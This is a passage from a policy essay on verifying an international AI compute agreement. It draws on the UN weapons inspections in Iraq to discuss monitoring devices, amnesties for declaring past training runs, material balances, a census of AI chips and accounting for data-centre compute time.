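People would still have to guard the equipment. The draft calls for continuous monitoring of everyone who enters the building and what they touch, sensors for stray radio signals, and random checks of the hardware. The agency would also have to allow a rival's devices next to its own machines. Iraq had accepted UNSCOM's cameras and the equipment that transmitted their pictures, and American technicians hid antennas in that equipment. An intelligence agency would remember this when a foreign engineer brought in a device, even if its stated purpose was harmless.

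Such hardware also reports only on the places where it is installed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes another network device, treats preventing undeclared computing as out of scope. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that even military data centres could stay cut off from outside networks and release only minimal statements of compliance, but acknowledges that these statements would not cover data centres without the devices.

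The approach works best for narrow questions. Engineers can in principle determine by measurement whether 8,000 chips took part in one run, as they could with the Soviet missiles. Determining whether the resulting model is dangerous is much harder, because AI has no equivalent of the neutron count that experts on both sides would accept. To judge the danger, inspectors would want to examine the model itself, and the host would have to expose much more.

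All these devices are meant to achieve what Daley calls filterability. The evidence of compliance must be separable from everything else that monitoring picks up. The inspected state must also be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, so that it does not have to rely on their promise to ignore the rest. UNSCOM failed badly by this standard, because Iraq could not check what was inside the camera equipment and had no control over the intercepted messages that Washington kept.

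A filterable system would have given Iraq grounds to reject both arrangements, and in the example it would protect the laboratory's weights and the agency's files. It would be less effective at protecting secrets that a rival can piece together from many harmless reports. Analysts might learn from a year of compliance statements how often the laboratory starts new experiments, especially if they compared the statements with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity use. They could also store the reports and study them again later with better AI. Daley notes that researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but calls it conjecture that anyone could do this for frontier computing against a hostile state. Filterability also would not stop ordinary spying from outside.

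Daley expects these problems to make one another worse. A host that fears spying will release less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Politicians on the other side may then raise their standard of adequate verification and demand more access, which makes the host more afraid of spying. Something similar happened after 1995, as the United States demanded more and Iraq became more convinced that the inspections were a cover for removing Saddam.

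To slow this cycle, Daley wants the two countries to test possible devices together before their negotiating positions harden. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods that later went into the system for verifying the nuclear test ban. AI changes too fast for that timetable, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing, perhaps starting unofficially, in which laboratories, chip makers and government agencies would find out what each device can detect, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning.

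## Making an honest declaration worth the inspected state's while

Even with good access and devices that both sides trust, inspectors start from the host's declaration. They can use a truthful one to work out where to go and what they should find there, but a false one can delay them by years. Iraq's first declarations, in April 1991, left out a great deal, which is understandable because the government still hoped to save some of its weapons programmes. Its reasons for hiding things after it had given up the weapons are harder to understand.

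### The cheater's dilemma

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes the choice facing a government that has lied about its weapons and must decide how much to reveal. Each new admission makes relief from sanctions less likely because it proves that earlier declarations were false, but continued denial also keeps the sanctions in place. In an Oxford lecture, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) traced this dilemma through captured Iraqi records and the private papers of Iraqi scientists and officials.

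In the spring of 1991, senior weapons scientists advised the Iraqi government to declare everything, since it could hardly hide programmes with thousands of employees and large buildings. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's powerful son-in-law, overruled them and decided that Iraq would declare only what foreigners already knew about. The intelligence services had to invent innocent explanations for everything else, and complained in memos that they could not keep this up even for a few months.

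In the summer of 1991, inspectors in Iraq photographed trucks carrying off equipment that had no use outside a nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, went to Baghdad and offered the Iraqis an excuse. He suggested that perhaps they had read the resolution differently and had not realised they had to declare such things. They rejected the excuse and insisted that no nuclear weapons programme existed, then admitted to one within days. Blix's offer was the closest Iraq came to an amnesty, but he could not have guaranteed one because several members of the Security Council were demanding punishment.

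Iraq was also hiding thousands of chemical weapons and its entire stock of biological ones, and it secretly destroyed them that year. After that, a truthful declaration would have been mostly reassuring, but Iraq could not make one without admitting its earlier lies. Iraqi officials later said they had feared that admitting even to destroyed weapons would bring an attack. The explanation is convenient for them, but several gave it independently.

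By early 1995 UNSCOM had solid evidence of the biological programme, and Saddam's advisers argued about whether to admit it. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, thought that Iraq had admitted everything else and might as well admit this. Kamel replied that if they did, they would live with sanctions forever. Iraq had hidden the biological work inside its chemical declarations, so admitting it would reopen files that were nearly closed. In July the government compromised. It admitted that it had made large quantities of biological agents but denied that it had put any into weapons, which, as Braut-Hegghammer points out, was a ridiculous claim.

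Kamel defected the next month, and Iraq, not knowing what he would reveal, handed over the documents it had been hiding. A 2004 CIA review, quoted in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, concluded that Iraq was genuinely trying to come clean and that major concealment ended in 1995. At the time, however, the documents described weapons that the UN had not suspected, and Western analysts took them as proof that Iraq was good at deception and confessed only when caught.

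The same reasoning applied to single machines. *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020), a blog post that quotes Gudrun Harrer's book, gives the example of a filament-winding machine, which can make centrifuge parts. Inspectors seemed to have forgotten about it, and an honest declaration would have made them ask what else Iraq had left out.

The dilemma was worst in 2002. Early that year Iraq's government considered publishing its old declarations in newspapers to answer American and British accusations. Officials objected that this would expose former suppliers, spread weapons knowledge in breach of treaties, and reveal details of Iraq's missiles. Braut-Hegghammer found no official who objected that it would expose a current programme. When Iraq compiled its long declaration that December, officials removed some historical facts they had declared before because they feared Washington would treat them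 as new violations. Critics then accused Iraq of withholding information.

### Officials who did not obey

Saddam also had a principal-agent problem, in which the agents who carry out orders know more than the principal who gives them and have different interests. According to Braut-Hegghammer, when Saddam and his ministers finally ordered full cooperation, many of their staff did not comply. The head of the directorate that dealt with the inspectors spent hours pleading with subordinates to believe that the order was real.

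The subordinates had reason to hesitate, because Saddam might later punish them for a disclosure he had authorised. They also feared the inspectors, because the records inspectors wanted could become evidence in court. Iraq had tested biological weapons on political prisoners, and senior officials talked among themselves about the Nuremberg trials. Some employees hid centrifuge designs and other documents in their gardens, hoping to sell them or waiting for the government to fall.

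Fear also spoiled honest efforts to cooperate. In late 2002 officials told staff at inspection sites never to mention nerve gas. Iraq had none, but the officials worried that someone might overhear a careless remark. The inspectors suspected that Iraq was cleaning up the sites. Saddam and his ministers also kept asking their own people to confirm that no weapons programme was running. Braut-Hegghammer thinks they asked because they could not keep track of their scientists, not because they hoped for a programme. Some of Saddam's senior officials did not believe him when he said that Iraq had no weapons.

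A government that signed an AI agreement in good faith could have the same trouble. It might not know that a company had bought smuggled chips, that a military unit had set up its own cluster, or that an engineer had kept a copy of a model's weights. Each would fear their own government more than foreign inspectors. A false declaration would then be weaker evidence of the leaders' intentions than it seemed.

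### A promise that Washington could not make

The political scientist Reid Pauly thinks this account puts too much of the blame on Iraqi mismanagement. His chapter "Sanctions with Inspectors" is part of *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025), which argues that a threat works only when it comes with a believable promise to stop. A state that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to give in. The steps that make a threat convincing, such as sending troops or assembling allies, tend to make the promise less convincing, which Pauly calls the assurance dilemma.

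The book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, describes three ways such promises fail, all of which Iraq faced. A coercer may use one punishment to back several demands, so that meeting one brings no relief. An ally or a legislature may insist on punishing the state anyway. The confession may also reveal something so alarming that the coercer demands more.

The trouble started with the ceasefire terms in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991), which set one test for lifting restrictions on Iraq's exports and another for its imports. Under paragraph 22, the ban on buying Iraqi oil would lapse once the Council had approved a compensation scheme for the war and agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. Under paragraph 21, the Council would review the limits on what Iraq could buy every sixty days, in light of the government's "policies and practices"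 and its compliance with all relevant resolutions. The oil test was fairly narrow, but it set no standard of proof and no date. It also required "Council agreement", so any of the five permanent members could veto relief.

On 22 May 1991, seven weeks after the resolution, Secretary of State James Baker told Congress that Saddam could not be trusted and that relations would not return to normal while he ruled. *Baker Says Sanctions Must Stay as Long* (Fletcher and Theodoulou 1991) reported this as a declaration that Washington would never let the UN lift sanctions while Saddam held power, and noted that it went beyond the ceasefire terms. A senior American diplomat repeated the policy the following February, according to *Sanctions Will Be Maintained as Long as Saddam Is in Power* (MEES 1992).

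The next administration took a similar position. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. She said Iraq also had to prove its peaceful intentions by obeying every resolution. In *Policy Speech on Iraq*, Albright (1997) called the evidence "overwhelming that Saddam Hussein's intentions will never be peaceful". This was formally a condition for ending sanctions, but she thought Saddam would never meet it.

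Iraq's ambassador protested the next day in the Government of Iraq's *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1997), which quoted paragraph 22 in reply to Albright. The letter was right about the oil embargo, since that paragraph requires only disarmament and the compensation scheme. Albright had the stronger case on imports, because paragraph 21 covers Iraq's conduct in general. Braut-Hegghammer is surprised that Iraqi leaders kept hoping for relief as long as they did, and thinks Albright's speech ended their hopes.

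A year later, Iraq accepted a new deal on access. The State Department said it would block any easing of sanctions even if Iraq kept to the deal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Albright Says Iraq Deal Satisfies Main U.S. Goals*. In October 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made Saddam's overthrow official American policy.

Other members of the Council wanted to reward Iraq sooner. *The Gulf War's Afterlife* (2021) describes how, by June 1991, a majority led by China, India, Yemen and Cuba was pressing to ease the sanctions because of the suffering they caused. Later France and Russia favoured lifting them in stages as Iraq complied, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. None of the governments that wanted to ease the sanctions could do so against an American veto.

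The split still influenced what Iraq disclosed. In the 1995 debate, Aziz wanted to admit the biological programme partly because France and Russia could not defend Iraq while such a large gap remained in its declarations. What helps friendly governments defend a state is a poor guide to what inspectors need to know. The split also tempted Saddam to try something other than disclosure. In October 1994 he moved Republican Guard divisions towards Kuwait, hoping that friendlier governments would use the crisis to negotiate a deal on sanctions. The United States kept the Council united, and he backed down.

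In 1998, shortly before the final break with the inspectors, Saddam Hussein told advisers that Iraq had carried out 95% of the resolutions in three years and might spend ten more on the last 5%. Worried that they might think he was still hiding weapons, he added, "We have nothing; not even one screw." He expected air strikes and chose them over further compliance.

Operation Desert Fox, the strikes that December, was meant to make Iraq cooperate fully. Instead, Iraq kept the inspectors out, and Aziz explained that sanctions had been bad enough without having inspectors too.

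### What pressure achieved

Albright drew a different lesson from the same years: "firmness is the only language the Iraqi Government understands". In 1994, American deployments made Iraq pull its troops back, and it then recognised the border with Kuwait. For five years Iraq refused to sell oil under UN control in exchange for food and medicine, and it gave in only after its economy had reached what the Iraq Survey Group describes as its 1995 low point. Iraq's decision to readmit inspectors in November 2002 fits Albright's view best. Iraq was facing an invasion and had less reason than ever to expect relief, and Pauly concedes that his theory does not explain why it gave way.

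Albright also had a serious reason for withholding sanctions relief. Iraq still had more than 7,500 nuclear scientists and technicians, and once the UN lifted sanctions, it might never agree to reimpose them. Iraq could not credibly promise to give up its weapons work, since nothing would stop it from starting again.

Pressure worked best on things Washington could see for itself, such as troop movements and access to buildings. It did much less to get Iraq to disclose facts that only Iraq knew. Iraq made its fullest disclosures in August 1995, when, by the CIA's later assessment, international support for sanctions was fading. Kamel's defection that month had made the secrets useless to Iraq, while the threats and promises it faced had not changed.

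Pauly's theory also has a weak point, because Iraq did most of its lying in 1991, a year in which he rates the promise of relief as highly credible. Iraq's first declaration was due on 18 April, a month before Baker's testimony. The hope of relief may have helped persuade Saddam to destroy his weapons, but he still lied about them.

In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was concealing things mainly to keep its options open. That was reasonable at the time. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge programme, recalled that he too first thought the cover-ups were meant to allow a restart, but had changed his mind by 1993. The agency erred by keeping its judgement after Iraq's motives had changed. A believable offer would probably have done the most good between about 1992 and 1997, when Iraq had little left to protect and still hoped for sanctions relief.

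### When confession pays

A simple calculation shows why such a government stays silent. Let B be the value of relief. If the government confesses, it incurs a penalty, C, and gets relief with probability q. If it stays silent, inspectors find out with probability p, and the government incurs a larger penalty, D. If they do not find out, it gets relief with probability r.

Confession is worth qB − C

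Silence is worth (1 − p)rB − pD

Suppose a state's weapons are gone, so the secret has no value in itself. Relief is worth 100 to the state but is only 10% likely, whether or not it confesses. The state loses 30 if it confesses and 40 if it hides the secret and is found out, which has a 30% chance of happening. These numbers are invented, but they resemble Iraq's position in early 1995.

| Situation | Confession | Silence | Better choice |
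|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | −20 | −5 | Silence |
| Discovery becomes certain | −20 | −40 | Confession |
| Both penalties double | −50 | −17 | Silence |
| Only the penalty for discovery rises, to 100 | −20 | −23 | Confession, narrowly |
| Confession carries no penalty | 10 | −5 | Confession |
| Relief after confession becomes 80% likely | 50 | −5 | Confession |

Iraq did confess in August 1995, when discovery seemed almost certain. When discovery is uncertain, doubling the penalties for both confessing and being caught makes silence more attractive, because a state that confesses is sure to be punished while one that stays silent may escape. Threats can still work if the coercer punishes only states that inspectors catch, not those that confess. Washington mostly did not make that distinction, and used each Iraqi confession as an argument for keeping the sanctions.

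### A laboratory with an old training run

Suppose that a year before an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose takes effect, a laboratory trains a model using 5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is five times their limit, but their draft forbids only new training above the limit, so the laboratory has not violated the agreement. It may still want to hide the run, perhaps because it used smuggled chips or fears that a rival government will demand that it delete the model.

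Iraq was already under sanctions and suspicion, and would remain so if it stayed silent. Nobody suspects the laboratory, however, and it will probably enjoy the benefits of the agreement whether or not it confesses.

Suppose those benefits, such as permission to run a large monitored data centre, are worth 100 and are 90% likely, and the secret model is worth another 50. If inspectors discover the model, the laboratory loses both and incurs a penalty of 100. If the chance of discovery is p, the expected value of staying silent is 140 − 240p. How high p must be to make confessing the better choice depends on what happens to a laboratory that confesses.

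| Treatment of a laboratory that declares the run | Value of declaring | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|
| It deletes the model and pays a penalty of 30 | 60 | Above 33% |
| It deletes the model and pays nothing | 90 | Above 21% |
| It keeps the model under monitoring, where it is worth 30, and pays nothing | 120 | Above 8% |
| The same, but the promised benefits are only 50% likely | 80 | Above 25% |

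A generous amnesty can therefore replace some intrusive inspection, but it loses most of its effect if the laboratory doubts that the amnesty will be honoured, as Iraq doubted the promise made to it.

Under the most generous terms, a laboratory that expects to keep its model will hurry to finish the largest training run it can before the agreement starts. Negotiators could limit this by offering those terms only for runs that ended before the talks became public. They might also decide that some models are too dangerous for anyone to keep, and would then have to rely on a higher chance of discovery to encourage honest declarations.

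### Terms for an amnesty

Chips need an amnesty at least as much as training runs do. The 16-chip cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues would put many owners in breach, including some who bought their chips legally. Owners of smuggled chips would have a harder decision, because a Chinese company that declared them might be admitting to breaking American export controls and exposing the people who sold them, much as Iraqi officials worried about exposing their suppliers in 2002. Promising to keep the seller's name secret would not help much if inspectors recorded serial numbers, since Nvidia could probably trace the first buyer. The company would need a promise that Washington would not prosecute anyone or seize the chips. The United States would lose some evidence about smuggling but get a better count of chips.

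The protection also has to cover individuals, because a promise from the other country would not reassure an engineer whose own government might imprison him. Before submitting its declaration, each government could give companies, military units and employees perhaps ninety days to report to it without being punished.

After that period, a late correction should carry a penalty, but a much smaller one than discovery would. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* similarly points out that if robbery carried the death penalty, more robbers might kill their victims. The lower penalty would have to end once inspectors had asked about the site or training run being corrected. Otherwise a government would do best to copy Iraq and admit each thing only when someone produced the evidence. It would also help to agree that a correction reopens only the parts of the declaration that depend on it, although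 Kamel feared in 1995 that too many parts depended on it.

Pauly recommends telling the other side what one already knows, so that it has less to lose by confessing. In 2003 American and British officials privately showed Libya intelligence about its nuclear purchases, and Libya gave up its programme. An AI verifier that did the same might reveal how an intelligence agency learned about a hidden cluster, and would encourage the host to confess to that cluster and no other. This method would make more sense after the amnesty had ended than before the first declaration.

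The state should receive the benefits if it passes a test that the parties have written down in advance. For example, inspectors might have to visit every declared data centre and find that the number of chips matched the declaration to within 2%. The benefits would start on a set date after that unless the parties voted to stop them. Under Resolution 687, by contrast, Iraq stayed under embargo until the Security Council agreed to end it.

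Voting would be awkward in an agreement between two rivals. If either founding member of the council that Scher and colleagues propose could block the other's benefits at will, passing the test would do little to secure them. Instead, a technical body could certify the result, and the two governments could release benefits in small matching steps so that neither had to trust the other with much at once.

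They would also need to keep the test separate from their other quarrels. The 2015 agreement with Iran became possible partly because the Obama administration separated nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy, and because legislation limited Congress's role in granting relief. But in 2018 the next president withdrew and restored the sanctions while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. Chinese negotiators would remember this if Washington offered to relax its chip export controls, which a later president or Congress could tighten again. Permission to operate monitored data centres at home would be a safer reward, because China could keep using them if Washington changed its mind.

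## Checking declarations against records and counts

Better terms would encourage honest declarations but not guarantee them, so inspectors also need ways to test what a state tells them. Inspectors compared Iraq's declarations with suppliers' records and with whatever they could count themselves. UNSCOM accounted for all but two of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported. It accounted for far less of the biological weapons programme, largely because it had so few reliable records of it.

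### What Iraq left out

UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999) attributes much of the later trouble to Iraq's decision in 1991 to limit its disclosures. The letter contains the reports that Butler sent to the Security Council after the inspectors had left.

Iraq revised its account whenever inspectors showed it was false. Tucker (1996), a former UNSCOM inspector, calls this pattern "cheat and retreat" in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*. He recalls that Iraq's declarations gradually came to resemble Western intelligence assessments.

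| Date | What Iraq declared | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| April 1991 | Some of its missiles and chemical weapons | Two-thirds of its operational missiles and the whole biological programme |
| March 1992 | That it had hidden more weapons and destroyed them in summer 1991 | Missile tools it had buried for later use, and five launchers it had kept until October 1991 |
| July 1995 | Production of biological agents | The bombs and missile warheads it had filled with them |
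| August 1995 to 1997 | 157 biological bombs, 25 biological warheads and 3.9 tonnes of the nerve agent VX | At least 600 kg of imported food for bacteria |
| December 2002 | Its old programmes again, and no new ones | About 650 kg of the same imports, which it acknowledged in February 2003 |

Iraq also kept changing the quantities it declared. In August 1991 it admitted researching VX, but it did not admit producing it until 1995, when it gave a figure of 240 kilograms. By June 1996 the figure was 3.9 tonnes. On chemical weapons alone, Iraq submitted three "full, final and complete" disclosures and about 20 sets of clarifications in seven years. After Kamel's defection, UNSCOM had to revise favourable conclusions it had reached by taking Iraq's word.

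Even a false declaration gave inspectors something to test. Iraq at first named only ten scientists in what it called a defensive biological programme. As Tucker recounts, inspectors noticed that the list had top officials and technical staff but no middle managers, and they eventually identified more than 150 scientists and senior technicians. They also suspected the Al Hakam factory, which turned out to be Iraq's main biological weapons plant. Iraq said it made animal feed and a bacterial pesticide there, but a dryer at the factory could make particles too fine to settle on crops and the right size for people to inhale deep into their lungs.

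Inspectors could read an AI laboratory's declaration in the same way. For example, they might ask why a company that reports only small training runs employs forty specialists in large-scale training.

### A balance that nearly closed

Contradictions of this kind suggest that something is missing but rarely show how much. For that, UNSCOM relied on the material balance, a count that sets what a state made or imported against what it used, destroyed or still has:

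Unexplained remainder = produced + imported − used − destroyed − found

"Found" covers items that still exist and that inspectors have counted.

UNSCOM had its best result with Iraq's imported missiles. Iraq said it had used 8 of them before 1980, fired 516 in its war with Iran, used 69 in tests and fired 93 in the Gulf War. UNSCOM watched another 48 being destroyed, and Iraq said it had secretly destroyed the remaining 85. These figures add up to 819, the number imported.

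A balance that adds up proves little on its own, because Iraq supplied most of the figures and could have chosen them to fit. This one became convincing because other people could check it. The foreign supplier gave UNSCOM its delivery data and the engines' serial numbers. Independent sources confirmed nearly all the Gulf War firings, since missiles that hit cities had many witnesses. Inspectors also dug up the remains of the 85 missiles Iraq had secretly destroyed and identified engines from 83 of them.

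Other parts of the missile programme had no such records and remained unresolved. Inspectors found no trace of about 50 conventional warheads that Iraq said it had destroyed, and Iraq produced no inventory for more than 500 tonnes of missile propellant that it also claimed to have destroyed.

### Food for bacteria

Growing bacteria in bulk requires a growth medium, a mixture of nutrients that companies sell as powder. In late 1994 UNSCOM discovered that an Iraqi state import agency had bought 39 tons of it for the health ministry. Iraq said hospitals needed it to diagnose diseases, but a hospital laboratory uses very little at a time, and *New Era Threat* notes that the medium had arrived in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms.

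The balance worked well at this stage. Iraq had declared no biological weapons programme, so almost the entire shipment was unexplained, which helped force Iraq's partial admission in July 1995. UNSCOM then tried to calculate how much agent Iraq had made, which was far harder. The two ingredients that worried it most were yeast extract, used to grow anthrax among other things, and peptone, used for *Clostridium perfringens*, the bacterium that causes gas gangrene.

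| Kilograms | Yeast extract | Peptone |
|---|---|---|
| Imported or bought, according to Iraq | 7,070 | 1,500 |
| Used to make biological agents | 1,964 | 45 |
| Lost or wasted | 15 | 705 |
| Left in 1991 | 5,090 | 750 |
| Remainder on Iraq's figures | 1 | 0 |
| UNSCOM's minimum estimate of what was missing | 520 | 1,100 |

Iraq's declared figures for growth media balanced almost perfectly, which made inspectors suspicious. UNSCOM thought that the figure of 705 kilograms for lost peptone came from "a calculation designed to bring the material balance to zero". Iraq said thieves had taken most of the peptone from a school where staff had stored it during the war, but UNSCOM had reason to think this was untrue. Iraq also admitted that it had forged documents about growth media. Its figures for how much media it had used were also uncertain, because it had estimated them from its production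 of agent, which was itself an estimate.

One can nearly reproduce UNSCOM's figure for peptone. It knew of at least 100 kilograms more than Iraq had declared, which brings the imports to 1,600. Iraq had used 45. In 1996 UNSCOM supervised the destruction of what was left, but many drums were open or wrongly labelled, so it could say only that they had held between 200 and 470 kilograms of peptone. With the higher number, the remainder is

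1,600 − 45 − 470 = 1,085 kg

This assumes that Iraq's story of the theft was false. If Iraq did lose 705 kilograms, and also used 125 for civilian work after 1991 as it claimed, only 255 are missing. If both claims were false and the drums held just 200, then 1,355 are missing. The missing amount can therefore vary fivefold, depending on whether one believes Iraq's claims and how one reads some of the labels.

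UNSCOM calculated that 1,100 kilograms of peptone would have been enough for 5,500 litres of concentrated agent, about 16 times what Iraq had declared. The missing yeast extract could have produced 26,000 litres of anthrax, more than three times the declared amount. Both calculations were correct about what was possible, but they assumed that every missing kilogram had gone into weapons.

In 1998, international experts reviewed Iraq's biological disclosure for the fourth time in 18 months and could not verify any component of its material balance, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the Activities of the Special Commission*.

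Five years later, UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) put total imports of growth media at about 43 tonnes and found that the overall account balanced to within a few percent. That was accurate enough for most ingredients. But 7,000 litres of anthrax would have needed only 140 kilograms of yeast extract, about 2% of what Iraq had acquired, and the records were not that accurate. Inspectors had also overseen the destruction of about 1,400 kilograms of media that nobody could identify. UNMOVIC decided not to ask further questions about yeast extract because the answers were unlikely to make the count more precise. It still wanted an explanation for the peptone and another ingredient, tryptone soya broth.

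### Missing shells and bombs

Chemical munitions ought to have been easier, because inspectors can count shells. Iraq said that in January 1991 it had owned 127,941 munitions meant for chemical or biological agents, some filled and some empty. These included 13,000 artillery shells filled with mustard agent that had survived the Gulf War, and another 550 that it said it had lost shortly afterwards. UNSCOM counted 12,792, which leaves

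13,000 + 550 − 12,792 = 758

Ritter (2000), in *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*, gives slightly different totals that leave 753.

UNSCOM pursued only the 550 missing shells. It attributed gaps of a few hundred among the surviving munitions to the difficulty of counting large piles of weapons, which seems fair. In the same stocks, it counted 7,305 empty rockets where Iraq had declared 6,880. Iraq had no obvious reason to under-declare rockets it then handed over, so the surplus of 425, nearly as large as the number of missing shells, was probably a counting mistake.

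The 550 shells still mattered because mustard agent keeps well. Inspectors recovered a dozen shells in 1997 and 1998 and found that the agent inside was 94 to 97% pure. Ritter argues that an army would need thousands of such shells for a serious attack, so a few hundred would hardly be worth hiding. In March 2003, an Iraqi commission suggested that approximations in Iraq's accounts had caused the discrepancy. UNMOVIC promised to review the new figures, but its inspectors left Iraq that month.

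A much larger gap came from a single document. In July 1998 an UNSCOM team found an Iraqi air force record of the chemical bombs Iraq had dropped in the 1980s, but Iraqi officials took it back from the chief inspector. UNMOVIC eventually received a copy. It listed 6,526 fewer bombs than Iraq claimed to have used against Iran, so if the document was right, that many more bombs were unaccounted for. A United Nations summary of Blix's January 2003 briefing to the Security Council says those bombs contained about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent.

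Iraq replied that an officer had compiled the list in 1995 without figures from three airbases, whose records were lost when the bases were occupied in 1991. UNMOVIC was still examining this explanation in March 2003. Inspectors could not tell from the discrepancy alone whether Iraq had hidden thousands of bombs or was only missing the files from three airbases.

### Why the books never closed

Iraq created much of the difficulty in checking its declarations by secretly destroying weapons in the summer of 1991. By Iraq's own account, Hussein Kamel ordered staff in early July to destroy the weapons it had hidden from the inspectors. Iraq later told UNSCOM that it wanted to get rid of items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process". This complicated and prolonged the inspections, because the ceasefire terms required international supervision of the destruction and nobody from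 outside had watched.

Workers blew up, burned or melted the weapons. Iraq claimed to have destroyed 29,662 chemical and biological munitions this way, and said it had also destroyed most of the relevant documents. UNSCOM accepted, based on wreckage and other evidence, that about 13,660 of the munitions were gone, although it could not count the pieces. Iraq said it had put another 15,900, all empty, into furnaces, but inspectors could not confirm this.

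Digging up destroyed weapons did not always help inspectors check a declaration. In February 2003 Iraq began excavating a firing range where it said it had destroyed its biological bombs, and within weeks it had recovered eight whole bombs and 94 base plates. But the biological bombs had the same base plates as a type of chemical bomb, and nobody knew for certain how many bombs of either type Iraq had made. UNMOVIC doubted that the excavation could confirm Iraq's account.

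The Security Council required a complete account of Iraq's weapons, but Iraq had destroyed much of the evidence it could have used to give one, a position Ritter calls a "trap".

The figures for wartime use were also weak. Iraq said it had used or disposed of about 100,000 filled munitions between 1982 and 1988, before any inspector arrived. UNSCOM had to rely largely on Iraq's figures for the opening stock in 1991, so an error in the war years would carry through every later calculation. Iraq refused to give details of its chemical attacks on Iran. Ritter thinks this was probably because admitting to them would have hurt it politically. Iraq therefore had a motive to leave the account incomplete even if it had no weapons left.

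Some omissions were apparently due to carelessness. In January 2003 UNMOVIC found 12 empty chemical rocket warheads in a storehouse, and Iraq said its staff had overlooked them since 1991. UNMOVIC said the discovery could mean that Iraq had no accurate inventory of such warheads. Without one, even an honest Iraqi official might not have been able to give a correct declaration.

The Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles, so most of the discrepancies in Iraq's weapons accounts must have come from faulty records or unrecorded destruction. Iraq's government was both dishonest and disorganised, and inspectors at the time could not easily tell from the numbers whether a discrepancy came from concealment or poor record-keeping.

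### A census of AI chips

AI chips are better suited to a material balance than bacterial growth media are. Each chip is a separate object that can carry a serial number, and running it doesn't use it up. Wartime use made Iraq's accounts much less reliable. The comparable entry for chips would cover only those that have broken or that their owners have thrown away.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, give a rough version of the count, based on data from the research group Epoch AI. The world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it could attribute 1.12 million only to China as a whole. The other 3.36 million or so belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million chips unaccounted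 for.

A million chips is only 5% of the total, but it is enough for ten clusters of 100,000. If the chips were as fast as H100s, each cluster would exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. The million chips could instead form 62,500 groups of sixteen, all lawful under the draft. Koopmanschap and Barten rightly use the figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

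Much of the remainder might not exist. If the production estimate were 5% too high, that error would account for the whole missing million. If 2% of chips failed each year (an invented rate) and nobody recorded which ones, about 400,000 chips would be scrapped in a year, as many as in four of the ten clusters. Other chips might be in warehouses, waiting for a building with enough electricity.

Tracing a chip to an owner also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI had identified data centres holding only about 15% of the chips, although it was looking just for large sites. Under an agreement, the owners would have to declare the rest, and inspectors would check serial numbers at each site. They would need to count at several sites at once, or a company could show them the same chips twice. They would also have to switch some chips on, because a dead chip looks like a working one, and record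 each chip's model, since a million of the newest could provide several times as much compute as a million older ones.

Because there are so many AI chips, even a very accurate census could miss enough of them to matter. UNSCOM accounted for all but two of 819 missiles, or about a quarter of one percent. The same error rate across 20.2 million chips would leave about 49,000 missing, which could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in six hours. A 2% tolerance at every data centre would allow about 400,000 chips to go missing worldwide. Negotiators should therefore set the permitted discrepancy as a number of chips rather than as a percentage.

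### Accounting for compute

A perfect census would not show what the chips had been doing, so inspectors need another balance inside each declared data centre, with computing time in place of objects:

Unexplained remainder = time available − declared work − idle time

Suppose that a data centre with 20,000 H100-equivalents reports on ninety days of operation.

| Entry | Chip-days |
|---|---|
| Available: 20,000 chips for 90 days | 1,800,000 |
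| A declared training run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 694,000 |
| Answering customers' questions | 650,000 |
| Smaller experiments | 200,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 136,000 |
| Unexplained remainder | 120,000 |

At nearly 9 × 10^19 FLOP per chip-day, the remainder is enough for a secret run of about 10^25 FLOP.

Inspectors can check the largest entry without relying entirely on the operator's logs. Training takes roughly six operations (FLOP) per model weight for each token, or word fragment, of training text. Training a model with 200 billion weights on 50 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^25 FLOP. At half the chips' peak speed, that run needs 694,000 chip-days.

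This calculation assumes, however, that the chips ran at half their peak speed. If they managed only 43%, the same run would have taken about 807,000 chip-days, and the remainder would fall from 120,000 to about 7,000. Inspectors could therefore suspect an honest laboratory whose software was badly tuned, and a dishonest laboratory could use bad software as an excuse to hide a run.

UNMOVIC also examined Iraq's claim that its fermenters, the tanks in which it grew bacteria, had often stood idle, even though Iraq had wanted as much agent as possible before the Gulf War. UNMOVIC had annual reports that it considered credible and that supported the claim for 1988 and 1990, but it had none for 1989 or 1991. It calculated that Iraq could have produced about 7,000 extra litres each of botulinum toxin and anthrax by using the fermenters fully in the undocumented periods. It then compared these amounts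 with Iraq's supply of growth media and found too little of the right kind for the extra botulinum toxin, but possibly enough for the extra anthrax.

Comparing two separate limits in this way is worth copying because it ruled out one suspicion without Iraq's help. The other suspicion grew, and UNMOVIC, relying partly on the anthrax calculation, stated a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres of anthrax had escaped destruction and might still exist. No such stock was found after the invasion.

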